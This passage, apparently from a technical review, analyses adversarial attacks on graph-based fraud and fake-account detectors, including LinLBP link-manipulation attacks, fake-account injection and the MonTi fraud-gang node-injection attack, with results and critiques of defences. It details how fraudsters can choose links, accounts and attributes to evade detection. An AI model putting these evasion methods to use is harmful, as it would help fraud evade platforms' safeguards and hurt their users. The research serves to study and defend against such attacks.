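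$$\sum_{t \in T} \left[\hat{A}^L\right]_{it}$$

which is node $i$'s total reach into the group. In the hub graph with two layers and a GCN's usual weights, leaf $b$'s attributes reach $b$ itself with a weight of 0.375, and the hub's reach it with 0.265. An attacker interested only in $b$ should therefore concentrate on $b$. Over all four targets, though, the hub's total is 1.23 and a leaf's is 0.89, so the hub should get the larger change. If the targets need to move in different directions, the sum no longer splits into two factors. It is also an uncapped sum of margins, with all the waste that implies.

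In experiments on 40 targets at a time, Mafi and colleagues changed five attributes per target on Cora and converted 23.0% of the targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to attributes. Their attack took about 5 milliseconds per target and Nettack about 350. The formula was also fast against the whole graph, but on Cora-ML it lowered accuracy by 57.4 percentage points, while a 40-step gradient attack lowered it by 76.2. The formula maximises the shift in scores on a simplified network, which doesn't necessarily mislabel the most nodes on the real one.

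When the attributes were continuous, the same changes did 97–104% of the original damage on four other kinds of GNN. When the attributes were binary, the other networks no longer shared the weight factor, and the changes did only 21–69% of the original damage.

The theorem doesn't cover links. A new link changes $\hat{A}$, and with it the reach of every nearby node, so an attacker targeting a group still has to search for the links to alter.

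## Hiding a hundred fraudulent accounts

A fraudster with a fixed list of accounts to protect has to hide the difficult ones too. Wang and Gong studied this problem in the first systematic work on attacking collective classification by altering links. They attacked linearised loopy belief propagation (LinLBP), which was among the most accurate methods of its kind. LinLBP gives every link the same weight, so an attacker can work out fairly directly what effect a new link will have.

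### Spreading scores along links

LinLBP starts from a few accounts that the operator already knows to be fraudulent or normal. Each account $u$ has a starting score $q_u$, which is $\theta$ if the account is known to be fraudulent, $-\theta$ if it is known to be normal, and 0 otherwise, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Every link has the same weight $w$, which is at most 0.5. A larger weight means that linked accounts are more likely to share a label. The final scores $p$ solve

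$$p = q + (A \circ W)\,p$$

Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, every entry of $W$ is $w$, and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, so $A \circ W$ has $w$ wherever there is a link and 0 elsewhere. LinLBP finds $p$ by repeatedly substituting the latest scores into the right-hand side until they converge. It then labels an account normal if its final score is negative and fraudulent if it is positive.

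For an account with no known label, the score is $w$ times the sum of its neighbours' scores, so the predicted label depends only on the sign of that sum. Wang and Gong used $\theta = 0.5$ and $w = 0.01$. An account linked only to a known fraudster scores about 0.005. If it gains links to two known normal users, its score falls to about −0.005 and its label changes to normal.

Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives $p = q + wAq + w^2A^2q + \dots$, so a labelled account contributes $\pm\theta w^k$ along each route of $k$ links. Influence in LinLBP therefore fades with distance, whereas in a two-layer GCN it stops after two links. In a dense network, the number of routes can grow fast enough to offset much of the fading. Since $\theta$ multiplies every term, changing it rescales all the scores without changing any label.

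### Choosing which links to change

The attacker has a target set $T$ of fraudulent accounts and wants all of them labelled normal. Let $B_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker changes the state of the pair $u, v$, by adding a missing link or removing an existing one, and 0 otherwise. Let $C_{uv}$ be the cost of that change. Wang and Gong stated the problem as

$$\min_B \sum_{u<v} B_{uv}C_{uv} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{FNR} = 1, \quad \sum_v B_{uv} \leq K \text{ for every } u$$

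FNR is the false negative rate, the share of targets that the classifier labels normal. The limit $K$ on changes per account reflects that social networks often cap how many friends a user can have.

Solving this exactly is hopeless for a large network. A graph of 21 million accounts has over 200 trillion pairs, each with a yes-or-no decision, and the false negative rate depends on them in a complicated way. Wang and Gong therefore considered only pairs that include a target, and let each $B_{uv}$ take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. They also replaced the condition that every target must convert with a penalty on the targets' scores:

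$$\min_B \sum_{u \in T,\,v} B_{uv}C_{uv} + \lambda \sum_{u \in T} p_u$$

The first sum counts a pair only once when both members are targets. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much weight the attacker gives to lowering the scores.

Changing any link can shift every score in the network, so the attack alternates between two steps. It runs one round of score spreading on the altered graph, then holds the scores fixed and adjusts each target's links by gradient descent. After four small adjustments, it rounds the values to 0 or 1 and keeps at most $K$ changes for each target. It changes a link between two targets only if the calculations for both select that change. The attack repeats the two steps until the false negative rate stops changing or it has run ten rounds.

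The gradient is $C_{uv} + \lambda w p_v$ for a missing link from target $u$ to account $v$, and $C_{uv} - \lambda w p_v$ for an existing link. A change is worth making when the gradient is negative. With $C_{uv} = 1$ for every change, Wang and Gong set $\lambda = 1{,}000$, so the attack adds links to accounts that score below −0.1 and removes links to accounts that score above 0.1. Known normal users start at −0.5, so they qualify for new links immediately. An unlabelled user qualifies only if the scores of that user's neighbours add up to less than −10, which requires a densely connected and clearly normal neighbourhood.

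These gradients include only a link's effect on the target that receives it. If the link also helps a neighbouring target, the attack accounts for this only later, when it updates the scores. It would therefore never choose a link to the hub because of its effect on the leaves, as the smallest attack in the four-node example did. The penalty is also the plain sum of margins, so the attack can keep reducing it by lowering the scores of targets that have already converted.

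### Four networks and three cost schemes

Wang and Gong used four networks: Facebook friendships (4,039 users with an average of 44 links each), email addresses at the energy company Enron (33,696, averaging 11), reviewers on Epinions who trusted each other (75,877, averaging 21), and Twitter (21.3 million users, averaging 25).

Only the Twitter graph included real fraudsters. For the other three networks, Wang and Gong copied the whole graph, labelled the copied accounts fraudulent, and added 10,000 random links between copies and originals. This prevents a classifier from recognising fraudsters by the shape of their neighbourhoods, but it also leaves them with few links to normal users. Fraudulent accounts averaged about 2.5 such links in the Facebook graph and 0.3 in the Enron graph. The Twitter graph had 145,183 accounts labelled fraudulent and 18 million links between them and normal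 users, or about 124 per fraudulent account.

Wang and Gong labeled a Twitter account fraudulent if Twitter had suspended it and normal if it was still active. In their survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) call this kind of assumption flawed. Sophisticated fake accounts can survive for a long time, and platforms close real accounts for other reasons. The fraudulent group therefore omits the fraudsters who were best at avoiding suspension.

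LinLBP received 100 known accounts of each kind, or 3,000 of each on Twitter. The attacker had 100 targets and could change up to 20 links for each, or 2,000 in total. The limit of 20 is generous on Enron, where it is nearly twice the average number of links per account. Before the attack, LinLBP detected all 100 targets in every network.

Wang and Gong tried three ways of assigning costs to changes. Under equal costs, every change cost 1, and under uniform costs, each pair of accounts had a random cost between 1 and 10. Under categorical costs, a change between two fraudulent accounts cost 1, a change between a fraudulent account and one of 100 normal accounts the attacker had already compromised cost 10, and a change involving any other normal account cost 100.

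The categorical scheme comes closest to a real fraudster's position, although its costs are invented. On Facebook with random targets, the attack changed 1,891 links at a total cost of 19,342, or about 10 each, which suggests that most of the new links went to compromised accounts. That would be sensible, because with $\lambda = 10{,}000$, the value used for this scheme, a link to an uncompromised user is worth its cost only if that user scores below −1. Under equal costs, the same attack changed an entirely different set of links.

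### Random, connected and well-placed targets

The attacker chose the 100 targets in one of three ways: at random, as a connected group found by searching outwards from one fraudulent account, or as the fraudulent accounts closest to normal users. Wang and Gong measured closeness as the inverse of the sum of an account's distances to all normal users. The table gives the false negative rates after the attack.

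| Network | Equal: random | Equal: connected | Equal: close | Categorical: random | Categorical: connected | Categorical: close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Enron | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Epinions | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Twitter | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

The attack's success depends heavily on which links it changes. Changing random links for each target achieved at most 0.06. A cruder plan achieved between 0.31 and 0.76 by first cutting a target's links to fraudulent accounts, then using any remaining changes to link it to random normal users.

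A connected group is easier to convert because many of each target's neighbours are targets too. For example, suppose an unlabelled target has ten fraudulent neighbours that score 0.2 each, and the attacker can link it to normal users who score −0.2. If the neighbours' scores stay the same, the attacker needs eleven new links to make the sum negative. But if six of the ten neighbours are also targets and the attack has already lowered their scores to −0.1, the sum is only 0.2 and two new links are enough. Accounts close to normal users are also easier to convert, because some of their neighbours already have negative scores.

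Wang and Gong concluded that connected and close groups are generally easier targets. Their evidence comes mostly from Facebook, where the attack converted 16 more accounts in a connected group than in a random one under equal costs. On Enron and Epinions, equal costs left almost no room for improvement, and on Twitter the gain was three accounts out of a hundred. On Epinions with categorical costs, the random targets were the easiest. Some further support comes from classifiers the attack wasn't designed for, such as LINE (described below), where the same Facebook attack reached 0.61 for random targets and 0.85 for connected ones.

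The attack was weakest on Facebook. Wang and Gong attribute this to the graph's density, because changing 20 links has less effect on an account with 44 links than on one with 11.

### Why the cost still grows with the group

Wang and Gong found that each additional target in a connected group cost about as much as the last, though one might expect the cost to fall if the targets help each other. When they varied the number of targets, the false negative rate stayed about the same and the total cost rose in proportion.

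They attribute this to the attack computing a separate set of changes for each target. The attack also used between 1,705 and 2,000 of the 2,000 permitted changes in every setting. The advantage of attacking a connected group was therefore more conversions for the same number of links, rather than fewer links. A joint attack might well need fewer changes, as it did in the hub example, but these experiments don't show how many fewer. Nor do they show that 2,000 changes were necessary on Enron, where every target converted.

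The attack also made some normal users look fraudulent, which a real operator would probably notice. This happened because the new links between fraudulent and normal accounts spread scores in both directions. On Facebook, the share of normal users labelled fraudulent rose from 1% to between 9% and 11%, and on Epinions it rose from 0% to 10%. Wang and Gong describe the increase as slight, but on Facebook the attack got roughly 400 normal users flagged while hiding fewer than 100 fraudsters.

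They also suggest looking for traces in the links, for instance by training a classifier to recognise altered pairs. One possible clue is the clustering coefficient, the share of an account's neighbours who are linked to each other. The attack lowers it because a target's new neighbours often aren't linked. But for connected targets on Facebook it fell only from 0.540 to 0.492, and an attacker who knew about the check could design the attack to avoid it.

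### Working with less information

The results so far assume an attacker who knows LinLBP's settings, the labelled accounts and the whole graph. Wang and Gong relaxed these assumptions one at a time and reported detailed results for Epinions. Guessing $\theta$ wrongly made little difference, as expected from the equation. Guessing the link weight wrongly mattered more, but an attacker who assumed 0.5 instead of the true 0.01 still achieved 0.88. An attacker without the labelled accounts could label a substitute set, using known fraudulent accounts and a sample of the others, and the attack worked better as this set grew. It worked almost as well when the attacker knew only 20% of the normal users and the links among them as when the attacker knew the whole graph. The patterns were similar when the attacker lacked all three kinds of knowledge.

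The attacker may not even know which type of classifier the platform uses. Wang and Gong therefore planned the changes against LinLBP and then ran seven other classifiers on the altered graph. Three were collective classification methods: ordinary loopy belief propagation, a method that spreads scores by random walks, and JWP, which learns a separate weight for each link. Three others, LINE, DeepWalk and node2vec, turn each node into a list of numbers based on its position in the graph and train a standard classifier on those lists. The last was a GCN.

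After the attack on the connected Facebook group under equal costs, the collective methods missed 92–93% of the targets, LINE 85%, DeepWalk 71%, node2vec 69% and the GCN 54%. The GCN had missed 5% before the attack. On Enron, its miss rate for the target group rose less, from 28% to 58%.

Nettack, which plans its changes on a simplified GCN, had roughly the opposite strengths. With 20 changes per target on the same Facebook group, it made the GCN miss 64% of the targets, LINE 58%, random walks 33%, loopy belief propagation 28%, LinLBP 22% and JWP 13%. Nettack took nine hours, compared with ten seconds for Wang and Gong's attack, and couldn't run on the three larger networks. A fraudster who didn't know the platform's classifier would do better with Wang and Gong's attack, which targets LinLBP. The share of targets missed was ten percentage points lower than with Nettack on the GCN, but far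 higher on every other classifier. Both attacks altered only links here, so the comparison is weak evidence about detectors that also rely heavily on profiles and posts.

### Adding accounts and leaving existing links alone

A fraudster can link an existing fraudulent account to a particular normal user only by persuading that user or taking over their account. Creating new accounts is much easier. *Attacking Graph-Based Classification without Changing Existing Connections* (Xu, Du and Zeng, 2020) adapts the attack on LinLBP to a fraudster who creates $n$ new accounts and chooses their links, but leaves existing links unchanged.

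The new accounts have to pass as normal themselves and also pull the targets across. For a set $S$ of new accounts, the attack minimises

$$\sum_{u \in S,\,v} B_{uv}C_{uv} + nC_{\text{node}} + \alpha\sum_{u \in S} p_u + \beta\sum_{u \in T} p_u$$

where $C_{\text{node}}$ is the cost of creating an account, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the attacker will pay to lower the scores of the new accounts and the targets. Three limits keep the attack from being too obvious or one-sided. A new account may have at most $K$ links, an existing account may receive at most $l$ links from new ones, and each new account must spend $r$ of its links on targets. The other links go mostly to normal users.

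If $r$ is too low, the new accounts barely affect the targets' labels, but if it is too high, the new accounts have too few normal neighbours to look normal themselves. With 40 links per new account, the best value was about 20 on Enron and about 16 on Facebook. At 30 on Enron and 21 on Facebook, none of the targets changed label.

Xu and colleagues made the task harder by giving each new account a starting score of 0.1, assuming that a platform is slightly suspicious of new users. With a link weight of 0.01, a new account looks normal only if its neighbours' scores add up to less than −10. This helps explain why 20 or 30 links per account weren't enough on Enron. All the new accounts and all 100 randomly chosen targets passed as normal with, for example, 90 new accounts of up to 40 links each, or 70 of up to 50.

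On Facebook, the attack converted at most about half of the targets. Xu and colleagues again attribute this to density, because the attacker can't remove a target's existing links to other fraudulent accounts. The ban on removing links is probably only part of the explanation, since Wang and Gong's attack converted 66% of random Facebook targets under similar costs, and only 135 of its 1,988 changes were removals. However, their attack could link targets directly to established normal users, whose scores are likely much lower than those of new accounts that have only just passed as normal.

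Adding more accounts didn't always help. The normal users who are most useful as neighbours reach their limit of $l = 20$ new links, so later accounts have to link to less useful ones. On Facebook, with 30 or 70 links per new account, conversions fell to zero once the attacker added 130 or more accounts.

Smaller attacks also needed less information. With 50 new accounts, knowing 40% of the labelled accounts was enough. But Xu and colleagues used the same Facebook and Enron graphs with copied fraudsters and drew the cost of each link at random between 1 and 10, so their results share the main weaknesses of the earlier ones.

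### Will normal users accept the links?

Both attacks assume that the attacker can add a link to a normal user without that user's consent. On a real platform, the user can refuse. Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan's survey gives this as the main reason for using links to detect fake accounts. A fraudster can write any profile, but has little control over who accepts a friend request.

*More Efficient Sybil Detection Mechanisms Leveraging Resistance of Users to Attack Requests* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan, 2025) cites an experiment in which fake Facebook profiles sent friend requests to students at a large university. Of these students, 18% accepted immediately, 30% declined and 52% still hadn't decided after two weeks. At an acceptance rate of 18%, a fraudster who needed 1,900 links to normal users would have to send more than 10,000 requests, and the users who accepted might not be the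 ones the attack had selected.

The same study uses refusals to detect fake accounts. It assumes that each user either accepts every request from a fake account or rejects them all. If the platform knows that a normal user rejects them all, anyone with an accepted link to that user must be normal too. The platform can test some users by sending them requests from dummy accounts, then test the newly cleared users, and so on.

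In simulations on Facebook data, 25% of users accepted fake requests, and the platform could test as many users as 1% of the number of normal accounts. The study measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random real one. For SybilSCAR, a detector closely related to LinLBP, clearing users in this way raised the AUC from 0.924 to 0.988 when fake accounts sent requests at random, and from 0.876 to 0.954 when they favoured popular users and users who had accepted requests before.

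These attackers followed simple rules and didn't plan against the detector, so the improvement might be smaller against an optimised attack. The fake accounts were again copies of real ones. A basic classifier that used only measures such as link counts and clustering had an AUC of 0.97–1.00 even without the extra step, which suggests the simulated fakes were too easy to recognise.

### Newer detectors and a guarantee

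Research on detecting fake accounts has largely moved to GNNs, but few studies test how well these detectors withstand attacks. The 2025 survey describes only two attacks in its section on the subject, and both hide one fake account at a time.

*RoBCtrl* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) attacked GNN detectors with a coordinated group of bots. The group had 100 automated accounts, 50 accounts run partly by people, and 50 new accounts whose profiles came from a generative model trained on existing bots. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and reward, used a surrogate GCN to choose which links to add. On Cresci-15, a sparse Twitter dataset with 5,301 accounts, adding 15% more links lowered the accuracy of six GNN detectors by 29 to 50 percentage points. On MGTAB, a dense dataset with 10,199 accounts and 1.7 million links, the attack added almost three times as many links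 as on Cresci-15, but this was an increase of only 0.35%, and accuracy fell by at most 7 points.

This fits the earlier results on Facebook, where density also protected the classifier. But in a second experiment in the same paper, a refined attack lowered accuracy by an average of 16.2 points on Cresci-15 and 15.5 on MGTAB, so a dense network isn't reliably safe. The study recommends looking for suspicious groups instead of individuals, but doesn't test a defence.

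*Active Learning on Adversarially Corrupted Graphs* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) gives defenders a guarantee under certain conditions. The attacker can add up to as many fake accounts as there are real ones, link them to each other in any way, and connect them to at most $b$ real accounts with any number of links. The defender sees the resulting graph and can pay to check whether particular accounts are fake, for example by having someone watch how they behave.

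Older defences limited the number of links between fake and real accounts. They often assumed that the real part of the network had no weakly connected regions, but measurements of social networks often contradict this. Counting accounts instead of links also better describes Wang and Gong's categorical attacker, who could run nearly 2,000 links through about 100 compromised users.

Bressan and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm can find most of the fake accounts if $b$ is small compared with the network's narrowest bottleneck. A bottleneck's width is the number of accounts that lie outside a large set of real accounts but have links into it. If some large real community touches the rest of the network through only a few accounts, an algorithm can't tell it from a fake one by its links alone. When fake accounts make up a sizeable share of the network, finding all but a fraction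 $\varepsilon$ of them takes roughly $b/\varepsilon$ checks, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The guarantee is much less useful against a small ring of fake accounts. It allows the algorithm to mislabel a fraction $\gamma$ of all accounts, and if the fake accounts have any links to real ones, $\gamma$ can't be much smaller than $n^{-1/6}$ in a network of $n$ accounts. For a network the size of Wang and Gong's Twitter graph, that is about 6%, or 1.3 million accounts. The algorithm could miss all hundred of the fraudster's accounts and still meet the guarantee.

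## Fraud gangs that add new nodes

In Xu and colleagues' attack, a fraudster creates new accounts to fool a classifier that uses only links. GNN fraud detectors also use attributes, so a fraudster who adds nodes has to choose each node's attributes as well as its links. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025) studied this problem for organised groups in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*. In their evasion attack, MonTi, a gang that already has fraudulent nodes in the graph adds more nodes so that the detector labels the old ones benign. The gang can see the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, so it plans the attack on a surrogate model.

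### Three kinds of gang

Choi and colleagues considered gangs that spread false news through many social media accounts, gangs that post fake reviews under several names, and gangs that work with doctors or insurance agents to obtain false diagnoses. The nodes in the three graphs for these cases are news articles, reviews and insurance claims rather than people.

GossipCop-S contains articles checked by the fact-checking site GossipCop. A link joins two articles if several Twitter users tweeted both. The graph keeps only the strongest 5% of these links, plus those needed to keep it connected. A gang's target set is the fake articles that one user tweeted. In YelpChi, a link joins two reviews if they have the same author, give the same product the same star rating, or cover the same product in the same month. A gang is either one user's fake reviews or one product's fake reviews from a single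 month. LifeIns contains claims from an anonymous insurance company, whose experts defined both the links and the gangs. The company asked to keep further details private.

| Graph | Nodes | Fraudulent nodes | Links | Gangs | Average gang in the test data | Average new nodes allowed | Average new links allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | 16,488 | 3,898 | 3,865,058 | 2,438 | 11.6 | 52 | 2,356 |
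| YelpChi | 45,900 | 6,656 | 3,846,910 | 1,435 | 4.9 | 25 | 2,120 |
| LifeIns | 122,792 | 1,264 | 912,833 | 380 | 5.5 | 19 | 130 |

These target sets are more realistic than random ones because their members have something in common, but the rules for forming them are loose. A Twitter user who shared two false stories may just be gullible, and a product's fake reviews from one month may come from unrelated people. On GossipCop-S, the average fake article belongs to more than five gangs.

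The rules for creating links also limit what a real gang could do. A new article is linked to an old one only if several users tweet both, and a new review is linked to every other review of the same product from the same month, whether or not the gang wants those links. MonTi can add links without these restrictions, so it probably gives the gang more control over the graph than a real one would have.

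An earlier attack, described in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023), avoided this problem by using a graph in which users link to the posts they share. A fraudster can create a link in this graph just by having an account share a post. The attack coordinated bots, partly automated accounts and paid workers to flip the labels of a set of posts. It used existing accounts and didn't divide the targets into gangs. Because it fooled ordinary GNNs trained to recognise fake news, Choi and colleagues' claim to be the first to study the vulnerabilities of GNN-based fraud detectors is true only of detectors designed specially for fraud.

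### Budgets when targets share neighbours

The gang wants as few of its targets as possible to keep the label "fraud":

$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t \in T} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_t(G') = \text{fraud}\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |V_{\text{new}}| \leq \Delta, \quad |E_{\text{new}}| \leq \eta$$

Here $\hat{y}_t(G')$ is the predicted label of target $t$ in the altered graph, $\Delta$ limits the number of new nodes, and $\eta$ limits the number of new links. In training, MonTi replaces this count with the capped sum of margins, divided by the number of targets.

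Choi and colleagues wanted better-connected gangs to have larger budgets because they assumed such gangs have more resources. If a gang's connections are measured by adding up its targets' link counts, a shared neighbour is counted once for every target it links to. Suppose ten fake reviews all link to each other and to the same 100 genuine reviews. Each has 109 links, for a total of 1,090, although only 110 different reviews are involved. A budget of 5% would allow 55 new reviews if it were based on the link total, and 6 if it were based on the number of different reviews.

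Choi and colleagues use the second count, $B$, which is the number of different nodes that are either targets or direct neighbours of targets. The budgets are

$$\Delta = \max\left(\left\lfloor \rho \min(B, \bar{B}) + 0.5 \right\rfloor,\, 1\right), \qquad \eta = \Delta \cdot \max\left(\left\lfloor \min(d_T,\, \xi \bar{d}) + 0.5 \right\rfloor,\, 1\right)$$

where $\bar{B}$ is the average of $B$ over all gangs, $d_T$ is the average number of links per target, and $\bar{d}$ is the average number of links per node in the whole graph. Adding 0.5 and rounding down gives the nearest whole number. The share $\rho$ is 0.05 for GossipCop-S and YelpChi and 0.2 for LifeIns, while $\xi$ is 0.1 for GossipCop-S and 0.5 for the other two.

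This removes the double counting, but the budgets are still generous. On GossipCop-S, a gang with about a dozen fake articles is allowed to add 52 new articles and roughly 200 links per target. Wang and Gong's fraudster could change only 20 links per target. However, the average article in GossipCop-S has 469 links, about ten times as many as the average user in their Facebook graph.

### Planning all the new nodes together

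A new node in MonTi can link to a target, to another new node, or to a "candidate", which is a non-target within two links of the gang. A dense graph may have thousands of candidates, so MonTi keeps at most 128. A small neural network scores each candidate from its attributes, its number of links, the number of targets it links to, its representation in the surrogate, and the targets' average representation. A candidate that links to many gang members can act like the hub in the four-node example.

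MonTi then feeds the targets, candidates and new nodes into a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which updates each node's vector using a weighted mix of all the others. The starting vector of a target or candidate is computed from its attributes, link count and surrogate representation, while that of a new node is random. A learned tag marks each node as a target, candidate or new node. After six layers, a new node's vector reflects the whole gang, its surroundings and the other new nodes.

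MonTi generates the attributes and links from these final vectors at the same time. If attributes are continuous, it scales each one to lie between the lowest and highest values in the original graph. If they are yes-or-no entries, it gives each new node as many "yes" entries as the average existing node has. For the links, it calculates a score between each new node $i$ and every other node $j$ in the list:

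$$e_{ij} = \frac{r_i \cdot r_j}{\lVert r_i \rVert\, \lVert r_j \rVert}$$

where $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the final vectors after one more learned transformation. Every new node first gets one link to a target, so that none is left unconnected. The remaining $\eta - \Delta$ links go to the highest scores anywhere in the table. With 10 new nodes and 100 links, one node might therefore have 40 links and another only one, whereas older methods would give each of them the same limit of 10.

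MonTi learns from the gangs in the training data and can then generate an attack on a gang it wasn't trained on in one pass. On GossipCop-S, training and attacking took about 28 minutes. Choi and colleagues adapted G-NIA, the attack from the earlier test with three targets, to add many nodes, and it took about four hours.

### Methods that add nodes one at a time or in batches

An attack that adds nodes in sequence has to fix the links of the first nodes before it knows what the later ones will do. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *TDGIA*, add nodes in batches. For each batch, their attack first chooses the links and then optimises the attributes. It prefers targets $v$ with a high value of

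$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}$$

where $d_v$ is the target's number of links, $d$ is the limit on links per new node, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. It multiplies this by a factor that favours targets the surrogate still labels correctly.

This rule makes sense for lowering accuracy over a large graph, because a new link has more effect on a node with few links. With 500 new nodes and about 50,000 targets, TDGIA lowered the weighted accuracy of twelve strong defences from 68.57% to 60.49%. The best entry in the contest that produced those defences lowered it to 64.87%. The rule can work poorly against a tight group. In the hub example, it would rank the hub last because the hub has the most links.

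*Cluster Attack* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the problem by allowing each target exactly one new link and no links between new nodes. Choosing the links then amounts to sorting the targets into clusters, with one new node for each cluster. The attack first queries the classifier to find which attributes on a new neighbour would be most effective at changing each target's label. It groups targets that need similar attributes, whether or not they are close in the graph. It then gives each new node the average of the attributes its cluster needs and refines them with more queries.

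With four new nodes on Cora, Cluster Attack converted 99% of targets when there were three targets, 84% when there were seven and 72% when there were ten. The targets were random papers, which often need new nodes with different attributes. The members of a fraud gang all have to move from "fraud" to "benign", so one set of attributes may suit many of them, as with the attributes that Yang and colleagues altered. The success rate may therefore fall less when gang members share new nodes.

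### Results on fraud detectors

Fraudsters often link to honest users and copy their profiles, which weakens the homophily that ordinary GNNs rely on. Several fraud detectors are designed to handle this. CARE-GNN uses only the neighbours that look most similar to a node. PC-GNN samples neighbours using a learned distance measure and corrects for the small number of fraudulent examples. GAGA groups neighbours by known label and distance, then summarises each group separately.

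The table shows the percentage of targets that each detector labelled benign when the gang planned its attack on an ordinary GCN. The last column divides MonTi's increase by the percentage of targets the detector caught before the attack.

| Graph | Detector | Before | G-NIA | MonTi | Share of caught targets converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.02 | 60.67 | 88.40 | 78% |
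| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.62 | 66.25 | 89.36 | 76% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.68 | 25.76 | 41.34 | 25% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.79 | 34.81 | 55.59 | 37% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.13 | 63.57 | 94.21 | 86% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.00 | 28.83 | 29.63 | 2% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.42 | 15.89 | 18.63 | 3% |
| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.17 | 16.27 | 19.78 | 4% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.68 | 17.13 | 27.25 | 14% |

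The figures after the attack are easy to misread because some of these detectors were already poor. PC-GNN missed more than half of the targets on GossipCop-S and YelpChi before the attack. After it, PC-GNN labeled 89.36% of the GossipCop-S targets benign, but MonTi accounts for only 34 percentage points of that. The rates also weight each gang by its size, so a fake article that belongs to five gangs counts five times.

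GAGA was much harder to fool than the other two detectors on GossipCop-S and YelpChi. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the way GAGA groups neighbours, which limits the new nodes' influence by keeping them among the unlabelled ones. But on LifeIns, GAGA was the most affected of the three.

Choi and colleagues suggest that MonTi did worse on LifeIns because yes-or-no attributes leave the attacker fewer options, and better on GossipCop-S because the graph is dense and its gangs are larger. The attributes can't fully explain the LifeIns result, because when the surrogate and the victim were both ordinary GCNs, MonTi raised the share of missed targets there from 27.72% to 99.47%, and for GAT, another ordinary GNN, the share reached 100%. The way the special detectors treat neighbours probably explains much of their resistance.

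On YelpChi, gangs surprisingly did worse when their surrogate was the same type of detector as the victim. Against CARE-GNN, planning on CARE-GNN gave 31.92%, compared with 55.59% when planning on a GCN. Against PC-GNN, planning on PC-GNN gave 69.93%, compared with 94.21% for the GCN. This may be because CARE-GNN and PC-GNN discard some neighbours, which gives the attack a less useful signal to learn from. But the GCN was also a poor substitute, because it missed 87.14% of the YelpChi targets before the attack, and the capped sum ignores targets that the surrogate already mislabels.

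Across combinations of graph, surrogate and victim, MonTi had the highest score in 25 of 27 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 21. Some of its rivals were badly suited to the task. TDGIA and Cluster Attack helped a GCN on GossipCop-S, where the share of missed targets fell from 46.70% to 42.93% with TDGIA and 43.67% with Cluster Attack. Cluster Attack also had to use a surrogate's gradients, because the scenario doesn't let the gang query the real detector. The comparison therefore supports MonTi for this task, but it is weaker evidence about whether it is better to add nodes together or in sequence.

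Unlike Wang and Gong's attack on Facebook, MonTi had almost no effect on nodes it didn't target. On GossipCop-S, the share of these nodes that CARE-GNN mislabelled went from 18.72% to 18.65%.

### Which parts of MonTi matter

In ablations on GossipCop-S, Choi and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the attack, again planning it on a GCN. The table shows the percentage of targets labelled benign. The figures for the full attack differ slightly from those in the main experiment.

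| Version | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.02 | 55.62 | 21.68 |
| Attributes copied from random existing nodes | 78.18 | 77.81 | 25.70 |
| Random links | 79.64 | 81.40 | 39.33 |
| No role tags | 86.12 | 86.98 | 40.21 |
| Random candidates | 88.25 | 88.38 | 39.13 |
| No candidates | 88.20 | 88.96 | 40.67 |
| Same number of links for every new node | 87.28 | 88.66 | 42.17 |
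| Full attack | 88.78 | 89.90 | 43.70 |

One of MonTi's main innovations is letting each new node have its own number of links, but this added only 1.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Selecting candidates carefully added little against CARE-GNN and PC-GNN, and somewhat more against GAGA.

Against CARE-GNN, about three quarters of the increase remained when either the attributes or the links were random. The large budget may explain this, since 52 new articles with over 2,000 links can do a lot of damage even if the gang places them badly. Against GAGA, the attack kept 80% of its effect with random links but only 18% with copied attributes, so most of the effect came from the attributes of the new nodes.

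Choi and colleagues also credit MonTi's success to links among the new nodes, which TDGIA and Cluster Attack don't use. None of the ablations removes those links or makes MonTi add its nodes in sequence, so the experiments don't show how much MonTi gains from the links or from adding all its nodes at once.

### Large gangs or large budgets?

Choi and colleagues divided the test gangs on GossipCop-S by $B$, the number of targets and direct neighbours. Each entry gives the percentage of targets labelled benign before and after MonTi's attack.

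| $B$ | Gangs | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or fewer | 277 | 48.04 → 58.69 | 54.46 → 61.63 | 16.39 → 27.95 |
| 11 to 1,000 | 316 | 51.30 → 83.39 | 58.35 → 86.44 | 11.59 → 27.97 |
| Over 1,000 | 316 | 55.00 → 98.70 | 61.41 → 98.22 | 28.66 → 56.14 |

For CARE-GNN, MonTi converted 20% of the previously caught targets in the smallest category, 66% in the middle one and 97% in the largest. For GAGA, the shares were 14%, 19% and 39%. In one gang of 35 fake articles with a $B$ of 3,645, GAGA missed 9 articles before any attack, 24 after MonTi's attack and 10 after G-NIA's.

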